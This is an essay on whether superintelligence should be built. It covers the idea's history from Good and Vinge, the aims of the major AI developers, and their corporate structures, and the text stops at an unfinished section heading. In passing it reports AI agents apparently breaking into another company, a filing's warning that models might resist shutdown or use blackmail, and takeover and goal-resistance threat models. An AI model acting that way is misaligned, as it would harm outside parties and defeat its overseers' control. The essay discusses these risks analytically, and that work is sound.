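# Should superintelligence be built? The ethics of the project and the aims of its developers

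## What superintelligence is and how it became a goal

Superintelligence is a hypothetical intellect far more capable than the best human minds at nearly every mental task. For decades, the idea was discussed mainly by a few statisticians, philosophers and science-fiction writers. Several of the largest AI companies now say they intend to build it. People inside and outside those companies disagree about whether anyone should, and most of the terms they use in the debate are older than the companies.

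### Definitions

The usual definition of superintelligence comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom, 2003) defines it as an intellect that "vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field". Bostrom counts wisdom and social skills among these fields, as well as creativity in science. The definition does not depend on what the intellect is made of, so it could be a digital computer, a network of computers or a piece of cultured brain tissue.

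His exclusions show that a superintelligence must be a single mind, with broad abilities, that far outperforms humans. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, does not qualify because it could only play chess and was not vastly better at it than the best people. Corporations and the scientific community manage feats that no individual could, but they aren't unified enough to count as one intellect, and a single person does many things better, such as holding a conversation. By the same standard, AlphaGo Zero does not qualify either. The program started with no knowledge of the board game Go and within three days played it better than any human. Its lead was wide enough, but its abilities were too narrow.

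Later writers have changed the definition. *The Problem* (2024), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that campaigns against building such systems, requires AI to surpass people in all capacities, including military and economic ones, but only "substantially". *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2020) adds that the AI must be able to bring revolutionary advances across the economy much faster than civilisation does now. A system that outdid every living scientist but had no social skills would not meet the 2003 definition, yet it might cause most of the upheaval that the 2020 definition describes.

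Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a lower bar than superintelligence. Both cover the range of human intellectual work, but superintelligence far surpasses the best people across that range. In *DeepMind and Google*, Hodson describes AGI as a hypothetical program that performs intellectual tasks at least as well as a person, though companies differ over the details. According to TIME, the physicist Mark Gubrud first used the term in 1997. The AI researcher Shane Legg came up with it independently in 2002 and popularised it with his former boss, Ben Goertzel.

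Many writers expect superintelligence to follow soon after AGI. Bostrom thought the step from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence might take days rather than years. MIRI expects no long stall, partly because transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, and because adding processors to a machine is easier than enlarging a brain. MIRI also points to Go, where programs went within about a year from never beating the weakest professionals to never losing to the strongest. This is decent evidence that progress won't stop at human level, but weaker evidence about how far beyond it a machine would get. Go is a closed game that a program can replay at enormous speed, and most of science and politics is nothing like that. Faster thinking may not be deeper thinking, either. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*,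 doubted that a dog's mind, run very fast for a thousand years of dog time, would arrive at any human insight.

The main argument for a fast transition to superintelligence is recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research to build more capable AI, which then continues that research. Bostrom thought a system could improve itself by designing better hardware and by changing its own source code. Whether progress speeds up or stalls depends on how quickly further improvements become harder to find. Vinge expected runaway improvement but also described how it might not happen. If people failed to automate the increasingly complex work of chip design, hardware would stop improving, and the world would end up with very powerful computers in which nothing ever "wakes up".

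Alignment means making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what people intend or value. Bostrom described the problem in 2003, before the word came into use. He argued that designers choose a superintelligence's original motives, and that high intelligence does not by itself supply good ones. He could imagine a superintelligence whose only goal was to serve humanity, but equally one whose only goal was to make as many paperclips as possible and which resisted every attempt to change that goal. Designers can switch off a chess program with a faulty goal, but they may not get a second try with a system that can outthink them and has reason to resist.

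That possibility introduces existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of permanently destroying humanity's prospects. The second part matters because people could survive and still permanently lose any say over their future. Estimates of the risk differ enormously. Bostrom and colleagues claim only that it is plausibly not very small, while MIRI's researchers expect extinction if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current methods.

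### Good and Vinge

Alan Turing, the British pioneer of computing, wrote in 1951 that once machines could think they would soon outstrip people, who should then "expect the machines to take control". *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) quotes the passage in a timeline of early ideas on the subject. The fuller argument came from Irving John Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on breaking German codes at Bletchley Park.

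*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one. Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would follow, after which people would never need to invent anything again. He expected someone to build the first ultraintelligent machine before the end of the twentieth century. The engineer B. V. Bowden had objected that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a person, because it is easier to produce a person by ordinary reproduction. Good agreed about machines of ordinary intelligence, but he guessed that if anyone could build one, doubling the cost would probably get them an ultraintelligent one.

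The paper was less of a manifesto than its reputation suggests. Good believed that designers would need to understand the brain or human thought better, and he spent much of the paper on a theory of how neurons store meaning. His interest came from work for IBM, which asked him in 1960 to evaluate the Perceptron, an early artificial neural network. He came away thinking that such networks were as likely as conventional programming to lead to an intelligent machine.

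Barrat points out in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* that people who quote Good's paper tend to leave out its opening sentence, which claims that human survival depends on building the machine early. They also tend to leave out his proviso that it will be the last necessary invention only if it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Good did not know how to control the machine and hoped it would tell us. He had lost that hope by 1998, when he wrote, in a third-person biographical note for an award, that he now suspected "survival" should read "extinction", and that because of international competition people could not stop the machines from taking over. Nobody read the note out at the ceremony, and Barrat got it from Good's long-time assistant after Good died.

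Vinge had reached similar conclusions in 1993, in an essay for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored. He predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He thought Good had missed the most disturbing part, which was that such a machine would be no more a human tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. Vinge considered the physical extinction of humanity possible. He had little faith in laws, because competitors would ignore them, or in locking the machine up, because it would talk its way out. He also thought superhuman intelligence could arise without AI, for example through ever closer links between people and computers. He thought those who started the process might be able to influence its course, but only through the initial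 conditions.

### The Singularity Institute

In July 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a mostly self-taught twenty-year-old, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian and Sabine Atkins. The institute stated in its official filings that its purpose was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. In Foresight Institute's *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*, a notice from the spring of 2001, Yudkowsky announced that the long-term plan was "to directly implement the Singularity". The institute would design and teach a "seed AI", a program that could understand and rewrite itself and would grow into the first AI beyond human level. Its staff got as far as starting a programming language for the purpose, called Flare, in 2001, but cancelled it in 2003.

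The institute then turned from building superintelligence to worrying about its risks, though accounts differ slightly on when. Wikipedia's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* describes it as starting out to accelerate AI and concentrating on the risks from 2005. Timelines Wiki dates Yudkowsky's own change of mind to between 2000 and 2003, when he realised that a superintelligence would not necessarily follow human morality, and the new official mission to 2007. "Friendly" was in the mission from the first year, so he can't have been indifferent to a machine's motives even then. More likely he came to see them as the hard part. The institute is MIRI, which now expects the project it began with to cause human extinction.

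The Singularity Institute was never large and built no important AI systems, but it had an audience. The investor Peter Thiel began matching donations to it in late 2005, and from 2006 to 2012 it ran an annual conference, the Singularity Summit, where people who took its ideas seriously could meet people with money.

### DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic

Demis Hassabis, a London neuroscientist and former game designer, spent a year trying to get an invitation to the Summit, by Hodson's account. He spoke there in August 2010 on how the brain's methods might guide the building of AGI, largely to get a minute with Thiel. He got it, and Thiel put in £1.4m of the £2m that Hassabis's new company, DeepMind, raised. Hassabis had founded it with Mustafa Suleyman, an activist he had known since childhood, and Shane Legg, whom he had met at University College London in 2009. DeepMind's mission was to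 "solve intelligence" and then use it to solve everything else.

DeepMind was partly indebted to people worried about AI. The conference was theirs, and one of the founders, Legg, shared their concern. He had called AI the greatest risk of the century and went on to lead the company's AGI safety team. Thiel, however, told the 2009 Summit that he worried most about the Singularity taking too long to arrive. The founders' concern about AI is clearer in the terms they sought when Google bought DeepMind for $600m in January 2014. Hodson, relying on an unnamed source, describes a contract that gave an ethics board control of any future AGI. All three founders reportedly sat on that board.

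OpenAI followed in December 2015, and fear of superintelligence played a larger part in its founding. That February, Sam Altman, one of its founders, had written on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and had recommended Bostrom's 2014 book. His co-founder Elon Musk had praised the same book and warned that AI could be more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Musk did not want Google, which now owned DeepMind, to be alone in reaching superintelligence. They set OpenAI up as a nonprofit whose research was meant to benefit everyone, with Thiel again among the backers. In 2023 Altman credited Yudkowsky with helping DeepMind find funding and with playing a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman was teasing Yudkowsky, who by then wanted the effort to build superintelligence shut down, so the remark should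 be discounted somewhat, but the events of the 2010 Summit support the part about DeepMind.

Dario Amodei, who had led research at OpenAI, left with his sister Daniela and several colleagues, and in 2021 they founded Anthropic, which described itself from the start as working on AI safety. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who had backed both DeepMind and Yudkowsky's institute, led its first large funding round. The people involved formed a small circle. Bostrom and colleagues thanked both Tallinn and Jack Clark, later one of Anthropic's founders, for commenting on their superintelligence paper. These people had read the warnings, and some had written them. They built the companies anyway, usually because they thought somebody would build superintelligence and that it should be somebody careful.

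### Systems in late 2026

In the 2018 version of their paper, Bostrom and colleagues still called machine superintelligence "speculative" and invited doubters to read the analysis as an intellectual exercise. Recent progress makes that harder to do. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, estimates how long the tasks that a model completes half the time would take a skilled person. METR (January 2026), in *Time Horizon 1.1*, gave 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. METR (May 2026), in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, gave 16 hours or more for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which is about the most its tasks can reliably measure. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles that people solve in full, the best model scored about 0.5% in March 2026. The ARC Prize Foundation (September 2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*,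 reported that this model scored 62.7% on the foundation's standard setup and 99.9% on one that uses context-management features OpenAI designed. The results on both benchmarks remain far short of Bostrom's "practically every field". AI is also now doing some of the work of making better AI, which bears more directly on Good's argument. Anthropic (September 2026), in a post on measuring the pace of AI development, estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate is uncertain because Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. Hassabis, who has a commercial interest in AI, said in a talk that Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) reported in June that he expected people to look back on the present as "the foothills of the singularity". He and his competitors are deciding, model by model,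 whether to train the next one, so whether to build superintelligence has become a practical question for them and for the governments that might stop them.

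## What the leading developers say they want to build

The leading developers do not all describe the same goal. Some write about AGI and some about superintelligence, while Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, prefers the term "powerful AI". Most have explained what they want to build and why in a charter, letter or essay, and a few add conditions under which they would hold back. These documents are partly advertising, and the companies revise them often, so their dates matter.

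### OpenAI

OpenAI's mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. Its 2018 charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Systems could meet this definition without outperforming humans at all such work or by any particular margin. The company planned to build AGI itself, but would also consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others build it. It argued that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI because safety advocacy alone would not give it enough influence.

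In the charter, OpenAI also promises to stop competing with a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" and start helping it if that project comes close to AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years. The promise is narrower than it sounds, since OpenAI would decide which rivals were value-aligned and would have to accept that one of them was ahead.

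In "Reflections", a post that VentureBeat (2025) dates to 5 January 2025, Altman said he was confident that OpenAI knew how to build AGI "as we have traditionally understood it". TIME reported his remark that the company was beginning to turn to superintelligence. VentureBeat gave OpenAI's definition of AGI as systems "generally smarter than humans", which is looser than the one in its charter and much harder to test.

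In June of that year Altman (2025), in *The Gentle Singularity*, claimed that "the takeoff has started" and that humanity was close to building digital superintelligence. He described OpenAI as a superintelligence research company before anything else. *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public*, a newsletter about the essay, describes the process he expected: AI speeds up research, the research yields better AI and robots, and the robots build the infrastructure for still more powerful AI. This is Good's feedback loop extended to physical production. Altman also warned that a small misalignment could do a great deal of harm when hundreds of millions of people rely on the system (quoted in The Washington Times, 2025).

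OpenAI restated its aims several times in 2026. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), published in April, listed democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. In it, Altman did not repeat the promise to stop competing with a rival and assist it, but he expected that OpenAI would sometimes need to work with governments and other AGI projects on serious safety problems before going further. OpenAI (2026) repeated the five principles in a policy agenda in June. Fortune (2026) reported that in July, days after OpenAI found that its own agents had probably broken into the AI company Hugging Face, Altman was still calling superintelligence "hugely positive".

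OpenAI set the strongest and most recent condition in a statement from late 2026, saying it would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gives up human control. It called it imperative to keep building smarter AI but proposed limits on how far superintelligence should exceed people. OpenAI said society must decide how far superintelligence should go, but it did not say who would judge whether a particular system met its condition.

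### Anthropic

Anthropic's stated purpose, in its certificate of incorporation, is to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity" (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, 2023). Amodei usually calls the technology he expects "powerful AI". In *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), he explained that he found "AGI" imprecise and loaded with hype and science fiction. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he also criticised people who discussed AI risk in language "reminiscent of religion or science fiction", which he thought had put the public off and invited a backlash.

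The system Amodei describes is more ambitious than its name suggests. He pictures a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", and *Dario Amodei, The Adolescence of Technology*, a short notice of his January essay, lists its five properties. The AI would be smarter than top humans in most fields, work alone on long tasks, use digital tools, run as many cooperating copies, and work much faster than people. Whether that meets Bostrom's definition depends mostly on whether the copies are unified enough to count as one intellect. Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI's fast-coming changes* reports that he thought AI "better than humans at essentially everything" might be two years away.

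Amodei's reasons are largely medical. He trained as a biologist, and his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he predicted that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. He also hopes for faster economic growth and a revival of democracy.

Amodei (2026) has a separate argument for why Anthropic in particular should build superintelligence. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, he calls this argument a "Race to the Top". If a careful company succeeds, it can publish its safety methods and attract the best recruits, and competitors then copy it. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices won them over. He admits that the strategy works best for the company in the lead and that being in the lead speeds up the whole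 field. He rejects a halt but adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. That is a real condition, but he states no threshold for it, and people who have built their careers on the opposite view would have to change their minds.

### The other American companies

Google DeepMind has stayed closest to its founding plan to solve intelligence and then everything else. Hassabis generally calls the goal AGI, meaning a system with all the cognitive abilities people have, and he describes it as a tool for science. He has more scientific results to show than most of his competitors. AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, won him a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* lists him with Altman and Musk among those who supported Amodei's September call to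 slow down.

Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, set out a different aim in "Personal Superintelligence", a July 2025 letter. He wants everyone to have a personal superintelligence that helps them pursue their own goals, and he contrasted this with companies that would direct superintelligence centrally towards automating all valuable work. Meta sells glasses that see and hear what the wearer does, and he expected people to use their superintelligence mainly through devices of this kind.

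Meta's tone had become more pessimistic by November 2026. Common Dreams reports that Alexandr Wang, the company's chief AI officer, wrote in a post that superintelligence was arriving and that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. He thought a good outcome was possible but would probably require the whole industry to leave its "default path". Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, agreed with much of this but noted that Wang had not said Meta would slow down or stop.

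Mustafa Suleyman, the DeepMind co-founder who then ran Microsoft's consumer AI, announced a superintelligence team at the company in November 2025. He calls its goal "humanist superintelligence", meaning very capable systems that people design for particular problems and keep within limits, rather than an unbounded and autonomous intellect. His examples were medical diagnosis, clean energy and personal assistants. The announcement came about a week after Microsoft and OpenAI revised their partnership to let Microsoft pursue AGI independently. A system that far outperformed doctors at diagnosis but did nothing else would not be a superintelligence in Bostrom's sense, just as AlphaGo Zero was not.

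Musk founded xAI in 2023 to "understand the universe". He has argued that a curious AI committed to the truth would be safe because it would find humanity more interesting than an empty planet. That is a guess about what such a mind would value, and people sometimes mistreat what interests them. Musk himself doesn't seem fully reassured. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*, he has long predicted that superintelligent AI would leave humans "like pet Labradors". SpaceX, his rocket company, bought xAI in February 2026, and Musk then described their joint purpose as understanding the universe and spreading consciousness to the stars.

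Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and formerly its chief scientist, started Safe Superintelligence with two colleagues in June 2024. They planned to go straight to building a safe superintelligence as their only product, and thought that selling nothing before then would protect them from commercial pressure. They wanted to raise capabilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead. In a November 2025 interview, Sutskever was less sure about going straight to superintelligence. He saw more value in letting people encounter powerful AI gradually, because it is hard to prepare for something you have never seen.

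### Alibaba and DeepSeek

Eddie Wu, chief executive of the Chinese technology group Alibaba, told the company's cloud conference in September 2025 that AGI was only a starting point and that the final goal was artificial superintelligence. He described stages in which AI first learns from people, then assists them by acting in the world, and finally improves itself until it surpasses them. He expected it to help with medicine, new materials and energy. Wu also had a commercial interest in promoting this goal, because Alibaba sells computing. The company had already planned to spend 380bn yuan on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years, and Wu said it would spend more.

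DeepSeek, which Liang Wenfeng founded in 2023 with money from his hedge fund, aims to build AGI. In a 2024 interview, Liang gave curiosity and original research as his reasons and said he wanted Chinese companies to contribute to the frontier rather than follow American work. DeepSeek releases its models for anyone to download, which spreads the technology widely but leaves the company unable to withdraw a model that turns out to be dangerous.

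### The aims compared

| Developer | What it wants to build | Stated purpose | Condition or limit | Statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | AGI, then superintelligence | Benefit all of humanity; empower individuals | Would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control | OpenAI, late 2026 |
| Anthropic | "Powerful AI" | Long-term benefit of humanity, especially through medicine | Would stop if it came to believe safe AI was impossible | Amodei, November 2026 |
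| Google DeepMind | AGI | Scientific discovery | Hassabis supports a slower pace | Alberto, on events of September 2026 |
| Meta | Personal superintelligence | Help people pursue their own goals | No "handover" of society to AI | Zuckerberg, July 2025; Wang in Common Dreams, November 2026 |
| Microsoft | "Humanist superintelligence" | Medicine, energy, personal assistance | Systems must stay within limits that people set | Suleyman, November 2025 |
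| xAI | A curious, truth-seeking AI | Understand the universe | Musk supports a slower pace | Musk, February 2026; Alberto |
| Safe Superintelligence | Safe superintelligence | Make superintelligence safe | Safety must stay ahead of capabilities | Founding statement, June 2024; Sutskever, November 2025 |
| Alibaba | Artificial superintelligence | Science, engineering and cloud services | No prominent condition | Wu, September 2025 |
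| DeepSeek | AGI | Original research, openly released | No prominent condition | Liang, 2024 |

Some of these differences are only in wording. Amodei's "powerful AI" would do nearly everything Altman expects from superintelligence. The important differences are about what the machine is for, because its purpose affects how capable and independent it needs to be.

Meta and OpenAI present superintelligence mainly as a tool for individuals. OpenAI's founders already wanted AI to be "an extension of individual human wills" in their first announcement, which Conn (2015) reproduces in *OpenAI Announced*. In *Our principles*, Altman offers a choice between a few companies controlling superintelligence and people holding power in a decentralised way. The Decoder points out that he leaves out a third possibility, many competing providers, and that OpenAI can therefore remain a central supplier while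 presenting itself as a decentraliser. OpenAI's late-2026 statement partly fixes this omission by favouring an ecosystem in which many companies succeed. But access still differs from power, since a subscriber can use a model every day and have no say when its owner changes it, raises the price or withdraws it.

DeepMind, Anthropic and Alibaba put more weight on an automated scientist, which is harder to limit. An assistant that drafts letters and plans trips does not need to be much cleverer than its user, but a system meant to cure most diseases within a decade probably has to make discoveries that no person would have made and work for long periods without supervision. A cap on how far AI may exceed human abilities would therefore hinder the scientific project more than the personal one.

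The founders of Safe Superintelligence originally wanted to solve safety before releasing anything. Altman, by contrast, believes in iterative deployment, releasing a series of steadily stronger systems so that developers and society can learn from each. He thinks OpenAI's early nervousness about publishing GPT-2, a language model from 2019, was misplaced but useful because it led the company to this method. Releases reveal faults that laboratories miss, but they also bring in customers and competitors that make it harder to stop, which Sutskever had hoped to avoid.

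Developers also describe superintelligence as a national asset, the American companies at least as much as the Chinese ones. OpenAI looks at AI through commercial, national and human "lenses" and notes that countries increasingly regard the most capable systems as vital to their security. Amodei insists that authoritarian states must not build AI first. Seeking a national advantage is in tension with a mission to benefit all of humanity. The two are compatible if the country that gets there first shares the benefits and does not use its lead against others, but no company can promise that on its government's behalf.

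### Prediction, plan and promise

The companies' statements often mix a prediction that superintelligence will come, a plan to build it, and a promise that everyone will benefit. *The Gentle Singularity* moves from the prediction to the plan within a few pages, and OpenAI's mission includes the promise. The three need different evidence, and accepting one is no particular reason to accept the others.

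The prediction depends on how fast AI is improving and whether that will continue. It could come true even if OpenAI closed tomorrow. People could also decide to prevent it from coming true, and Wang, unusually for someone in his job, asked the industry to rethink the assumption that superintelligence is inevitable.

The companies have signed computing contracts worth hundreds of billions of dollars. These contracts are strong evidence that the companies are serious about building AI, but weaker evidence that they are serious about building superintelligence, because a company that only wanted to sell a very good coding assistant would also buy a great many chips.

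The promise that AGI will benefit everyone has the least support. OpenAI's mission is to "ensure" that it does, yet in *Our principles* Altman concedes that no AI lab can ensure a good future alone and that governments may need new economic models to spread the gains. A company can give people cheap access to a model, but it can't decide who keeps a job, how a state taxes the profits or what an army does with the technology.

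Treating the claims as one also lets a company take more credit than it deserves. If superintelligence is coming whoever builds it, the cures are coming too, and a developer can claim credit only for changing when they arrive, how safely, and who benefits. Amodei's argument for Anthropic is mostly consistent with this, since he claims that the company's existence lowers the total risk. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence in order to race to the top, and that its example encourages others to do both.

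### OpenAI's change of structure

OpenAI started as a nonprofit so that financial pressure would not determine its work. Its 2015 announcement described the work as "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Willison traced the mission through OpenAI's tax filings and found the same phrase in the 2016 version, along with a wish to help the world build safe AI. OpenAI's current one-sentence mission includes neither the phrase nor that wish.

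Computing costs soon exceeded what the original plan could fund. In 2019 OpenAI created a subsidiary that could take investment and pay investors limited returns. Brockman and Sutskever wrote in *The OpenAI Mission* that the purpose was "to raise more capital" for building safe AGI and distributing its benefits. In October 2025 the subsidiary became a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors may weigh a stated public purpose and the interests of people it affects alongside shareholders' returns. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept about a quarter of the shares and the power to appoint the board. It still has formal control, but investors' returns are no longer capped.

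On 18 May 2026, a federal jury ruled against Musk in his lawsuit over OpenAI's move away from its nonprofit origins. A separate report by Fortune (2026) covers a paper on what Fried and coauthors call the "Ben & Jerry's risk". When Unilever bought the ice-cream maker in 2000, it agreed to independent directors who chose their own successors and could overrule Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. According to the paper, such guardians can harm investors and also bring about the opposite of what they were there to protect. OpenAI and Anthropic both rely on guardians of this kind, and Fried thinks OpenAI's restructuring leaves the problem unsolved.

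OpenAI may list its shares in 2027. It is reportedly seeking new investment at a valuation of $1.25tn, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026).

### Anthropic's flotation

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they doubted that it was on a path to develop AI safely, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). Anthropic was the first to go public, and began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 after selling shares at $83 each, which valued it at around $1.5tn. The offering raised $81.3bn, the most on record, and private placements brought the total to more than $107bn. The seven founders sold over 23 million of their own shares, worth about $1.9bn at the offer price. According to The Paypers, they still hold about 10% of the company, worth roughly $150bn. They have pledged to give away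 80% of their wealth.

Anthropic has been a public benefit corporation from the start and added a further safeguard, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trustees hold a special class of shares that lets them choose directors but pays them nothing. According to Kingston, a business ethicist, Trust-appointed directors became a majority of the board in April 2026, but he doubts how much influence the Trust has, and the prospectus gives reasons for doubt. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the founders collectively control a single share with 50.1% of the vote on ordinary matters, however many shares the company issues later. Together with the employees, they can also overrule the Trust. Outside investors can vote but don't have enough votes to win, so the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) concludes that they will have no voice in how Anthropic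 is run.

This arrangement protects the mission from shareholders who only want profit, but does much less to protect it from founders who change their minds or are wrong. In a public benefit corporation, only shareholders can sue to enforce the public purpose, so the wider public cannot, even though the company exists to benefit humanity.

In a letter in Anthropic's prospectus, the founders promise to help "bring forth an age of miracles" and tell shareholders that they become part of the effort (Ya Libnan, *Anthropic IPO live updates*, 2026). In a risk section of more than 90 pages, the company warns that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", that models might resist shutdown or resort to blackmail, and that new models might arrive too fast for it to evaluate them properly. David Hsu of the Wharton School thinks Anthropic is asking investors to fund a race to more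 autonomous AI while admitting that capability could outpace safety (quoted in CBS News, *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*). Anthropic also says it cannot assure investors that it will achieve its purpose of benefiting humanity.

In thezvi's interpretation, AI that improves AI is the core of Anthropic's business plan, and the company expects to lose to its rivals without it. According to the filing, each version of Claude directly speeds up work on the next. Amodei wrote on 25 November that he did not expect it to be safe for Claude to build successive frontier models entirely on its own. The business plan is compatible with that position only while people stay involved in building the models, and competition gives every company a reason to involve them less.

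Anthropic also has large computing bills to pay. *Anthropic clinches biggest IPO ever with $81 billion offering* (2026) puts its computing commitments at nearly $900bn, about eleven times its annualised revenue of $81bn at the end of October. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) reports that up to $120.5bn of this is due to go to SpaceX's AI business, a direct competitor, for the use of its chips. The company is not desperate for money, since most of its $80.7bn loss in the first half of 2026 was an accounting charge that reflected its own rising value, and it still had most of the cash it had raised. But it has promised to spend on a scale that makes sense only if its models keep getting much better and customers keep paying more for them.

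### What the money says about motive

None of this shows that the founders are motivated by money. Several of them talked about superintelligence when it attracted little investment and some ridicule, and OpenAI's founders set it up as a nonprofit that paid investors nothing. But unselfish motives can be distorted too. Someone who wants only to cure diseases, and believes this requires a frontier AI company, will need chips, then investors, then revenue, and will find reasons why each new model is necessary. OpenAI has changed its structure to accommodate investors every time it has needed more capital.

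Amodei has argued that commercial success and safety conflict less than they seem to. Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025) summarises his view that businesses want models they can understand and control, and that these are also the models that avoid disaster. This is plausible for everyday reliability, because customers don't want an assistant that deletes their files. It is less plausible when safety requires delay, and in September Amodei himself warned that commercial incentives could drive a race to the bottom.

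The warnings in the prospectus are weak evidence of whether the company believes them. Companies list every risk they can think of, partly so that shareholders cannot later sue them for hiding one, and a lawyer who thought extinction very unlikely might still include it. Statements that employees make without a lawyer's prompting are better evidence. In September Evan Hubinger, who leads safety work at Anthropic, wrote that he and his colleagues "really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". This makes it hard to dismiss talk of the danger as a sales pitch, but it also makes the decision to keep building harder to explain to anyone who doesn't share their confidence that they can manage the danger.

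Actions that require a company to give something up are better evidence still. On 30 November, eleven days after the flotation, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. He called this a substantial concession because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that the shares rose 15.9% that day. Many things can move a share price in a day, but investors evidently did not punish the decision. Amodei has said that he will extend the delay if he is not satisfied with progress on safety by January, and a longer delay would be a harder test of the company's commitment to its mission.

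## The case for building it for its benefits

People who want superintelligence for its benefits start from the claim that a shortage of intelligence holds back progress against disease, poverty and scarcity. There are only so many good researchers, they think at human speed, and each knows a small part of one field. Far more intelligence would therefore bring cures and cheap energy sooner. A cure that arrives ten years earlier saves everyone the disease would have killed in those ten years. On this view, even Anthropic's six-week postponement of its next model will mean that some people die who would otherwise have been saved, though nobody can identify them.

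Bostrom made a very general version of this claim in 2003, predicting that a superintelligence would quickly develop any technology people can now foresee, including the means to end ageing and disease. Amodei's version is more modest and much more detailed, which makes it easier to test.

### How AI would speed up biology

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei imagines his "country of geniuses" as millions of copies of an AI model, each working ten to a hundred times as fast as a person. They could work on many problems at once and run experiments by controlling laboratory robots or directing people. He stresses that he means a "virtual biologist" rather than a tool for analysing data. It would do nearly everything biologists do, including inventing new ways to measure things.

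He thinks that perhaps one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique such as CRISPR gene editing or mRNA vaccines, drives more than half of all progress in biology. He guesses that AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as often, which would fit 50 to 100 years of progress into five to ten. As evidence, he notes that the same few researchers often make several of these discoveries, which suggests skill rather than luck. He also notes that many could have come sooner. For example, biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to see that they could edit genes with it.

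This evidence is suggestive but weaker than it looks. Researchers who succeed once get more money and better students, which would also help them succeed again. A missed discovery is obvious only after somebody has made it. Some of those 25 years may also have been spent building the knowledge that gene editing depended on, rather than waiting for someone clever enough.

Amodei thinks other factors limit what intelligence can achieve. An air force short of planes gains nothing by hiring more pilots, and at some point a laboratory gains little from more intelligence. Cells take days to grow, animal studies take months, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones. Particle physicists have too little data to choose among their many theories. Chaotic systems stay unpredictable however clever the forecaster, and laws, habits and physics also impose limits. He is therefore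 very sceptical that AI could produce a century of progress in one year, however many copies are running. But he expects AI to get around some of these limits eventually, for example by developing cell experiments that replace slower animal studies.

Within those five to ten years, he predicts, people could prevent or treat nearly all natural infectious disease, prevent Alzheimer's, cure most mental illness and double the human lifespan to about 150. He admits that he used no rigorous method to produce the list and that it will almost certainly prove wrong in the details. His cancer forecast shows how imprecise the list is. He notes that cancer death rates have been falling by about 2% a year, and thinks a reduction of 95% or more is possible. At 2% a year, they would fall by 64% in fifty years and by 87% in a hundred, which is still less than he forecasts.

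Amodei calls all this the "compressed 21st century", meaning progress that human biologists would have made anyway, but later. The gain is mostly that this progress comes sooner, which benefits people who would otherwise die before it arrived, probably including most people now alive. Bostrom has made detailed calculations on the separate question of how much risk this gain would justify.

### OpenAI's mathematics manuscripts

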